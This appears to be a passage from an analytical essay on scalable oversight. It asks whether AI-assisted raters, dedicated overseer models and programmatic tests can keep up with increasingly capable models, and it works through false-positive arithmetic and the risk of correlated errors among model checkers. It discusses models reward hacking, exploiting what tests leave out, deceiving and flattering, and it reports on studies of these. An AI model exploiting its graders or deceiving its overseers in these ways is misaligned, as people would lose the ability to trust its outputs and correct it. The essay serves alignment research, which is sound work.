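Even visible, steady progress in alignment might be too slow. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes. If the failure rate halves while the average harm from each failure grows tenfold, the expected harm over the same number of tasks is five times higher.

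### Can AI assistance keep pace?

People's ability to judge answers will improve slowly, if at all, so assisted rating depends on improving the assistants. Belrose and Pope expected each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. The commenter who replied to Hubinger similarly argued that current models are smart and aligned enough to monitor their successors. Leike has a more limited goal. He wants people to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and more trustworthy, then let it work out how to align superintelligence.

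How much assistants must improve depends on how fast unaided judgment gets worse. Suppose people alone approve 50% of a model's wrong answers, and an assistant gets them to reject 40% of the errors they would have approved. Their false positive rate with the assistant is then 30%. If a stronger model raises the unaided rate to 90%, the assistant must get people to reject two-thirds of the errors they would have approved to keep the assisted rate at 30%. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, models' ability to criticise summaries improved faster than the flaws became harder to criticise, but nobody knows whether this continues once models are superhuman.

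Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no simple test for whether an answer is good, and made little progress. They suspect that the fuzzy tasks for which they have trusted labels don't benefit much from reasoning, so their methods had little to add. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects improving a model to feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

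One reader's reply to *Alignment is not solved* raises a problem that better assistants might not solve. Science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most of the research and checking, they may all make the same mistake. If three checkers each miss 30% of errors independently, all three will miss a given error 2.7% of the time. If they all miss the same errors, that rises to 30%. Using models from different developers might help, but only if their training data and methods lead to different errors.

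A comment on Leike's 2022 post warns that alignment work may always lag behind capabilities, even if assistants keep getting better. Leike similarly conceded in 2026 that automated AI research might leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

Christiano has become more specific about the odds. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November (Patel, 2026), he says he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving AI. His estimate is for control as a whole and for each approach separately, so it can't be converted into a false positive rate. Several approaches together might do better than any one alone.

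In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called in September for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary with the same title, summarises Pachocki as saying that nobody is prepared for the consequences of self-improving AI, which Pachocki expects within a few years. According to the same summary, OpenAI is willing to hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary but can't solve the problem alone. Holding back would slow the growth of the capability gap and give assistants time to catch up, so it would partly substitute for accurate forecasting.

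Another proposal is to train a model specifically to oversee others. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan at the research organisation Transluce to train a model on a large collection of experiments on another AI system. Researchers would then reward the model for correct answers to oversight questions they can verify, and teach it to answer questions in ordinary language. A developer might ask it whether another model is trying to solve a task or exploiting a flaw in the reward. Because the reward comes from verified answers, the overseer wouldn't learn simply to please its users. It would still have to answer questions unlike those it trained on, and the plan doesn't forecast how often those answers would be right.

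Engels and colleagues come closest to a numerical forecast for assisted rating. They estimated that debate would do barely better than chance at a gap of 400 points in general ability. The other writers disagree about whether assisted raters will keep up, but don't say what false positive rate would count as keeping up.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some of this argument may matter less if developers rely less on human approval and more on verifiable rewards, which don't reward a mistake for being persuasive. One of Leike's examples in 2022 was a theorem prover whose proofs another program checks. On tasks like this, the false positive rate should depend on the quality of the checker, not on the capability gap between people and the model.

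Few checkers are that good. The test program in Beigi and colleagues' experiments, for example, was faulty. Replacing raters with tests removes the model's incentive to sound convincing, but the model can still exploit whatever the tests leave out.

Researchers have begun to apply the same approach to alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, measured the result on public benchmarks and tried again.

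The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These results look more encouraging than Lindsey's remark about poor generalization, although moving to a model 4.7 times larger is a modest step compared with moving to a superhuman one.

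Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark measures whether a fix works. They contrast it with hard-to-supervise tasks, where flawed human judgment could let an automated researcher's errors through. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that benchmarks can quantify common failures but that the success of alignment research is extremely hard to measure. Deception on a benchmark clearly shows a problem, but a model that passes may still deceive people in ways nobody thought to test.

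That leaves people to decide what the tests should measure. For example, somebody has to judge whether a set of tests covers what a program's users need. Raters can get this wrong too, and one bad decision about a test can affect every answer it later scores.

People also have to judge work that has no reliable test, such as whether a research direction is promising or a long-term plan is wise. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* distinguishes the parts of alignment research that are easier to evaluate from those that are harder. For harder areas, Leike suggests writing a detailed list of criteria, training against it, and revising it until it is difficult to exploit. But people can revise the list only in response to exploits they notice.

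Developers might hope that habits learned on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that can't be checked. The reader who raised the problem of shared errors is doubtful. Human writing now connects the two kinds of task, because people publish explanations alongside their proofs. Such examples will be rarer once models go beyond what people have done, and preference data may then have more influence on how models handle tasks without a test. Human ratings would make up a smaller share of training overall, but they would have the most influence on the tasks people are least able to judge.

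The average false positive rate could hide this. Suppose tests approve 1% of wrong answers and human raters approve 60%, with wrong answers equally common on both kinds of task. If half the tasks have tests, the overall rate is about 30%. If developers extend tests to 90% of tasks, the overall rate falls to about 7%, but raters still approve 60% of the wrong answers on the remaining tasks.
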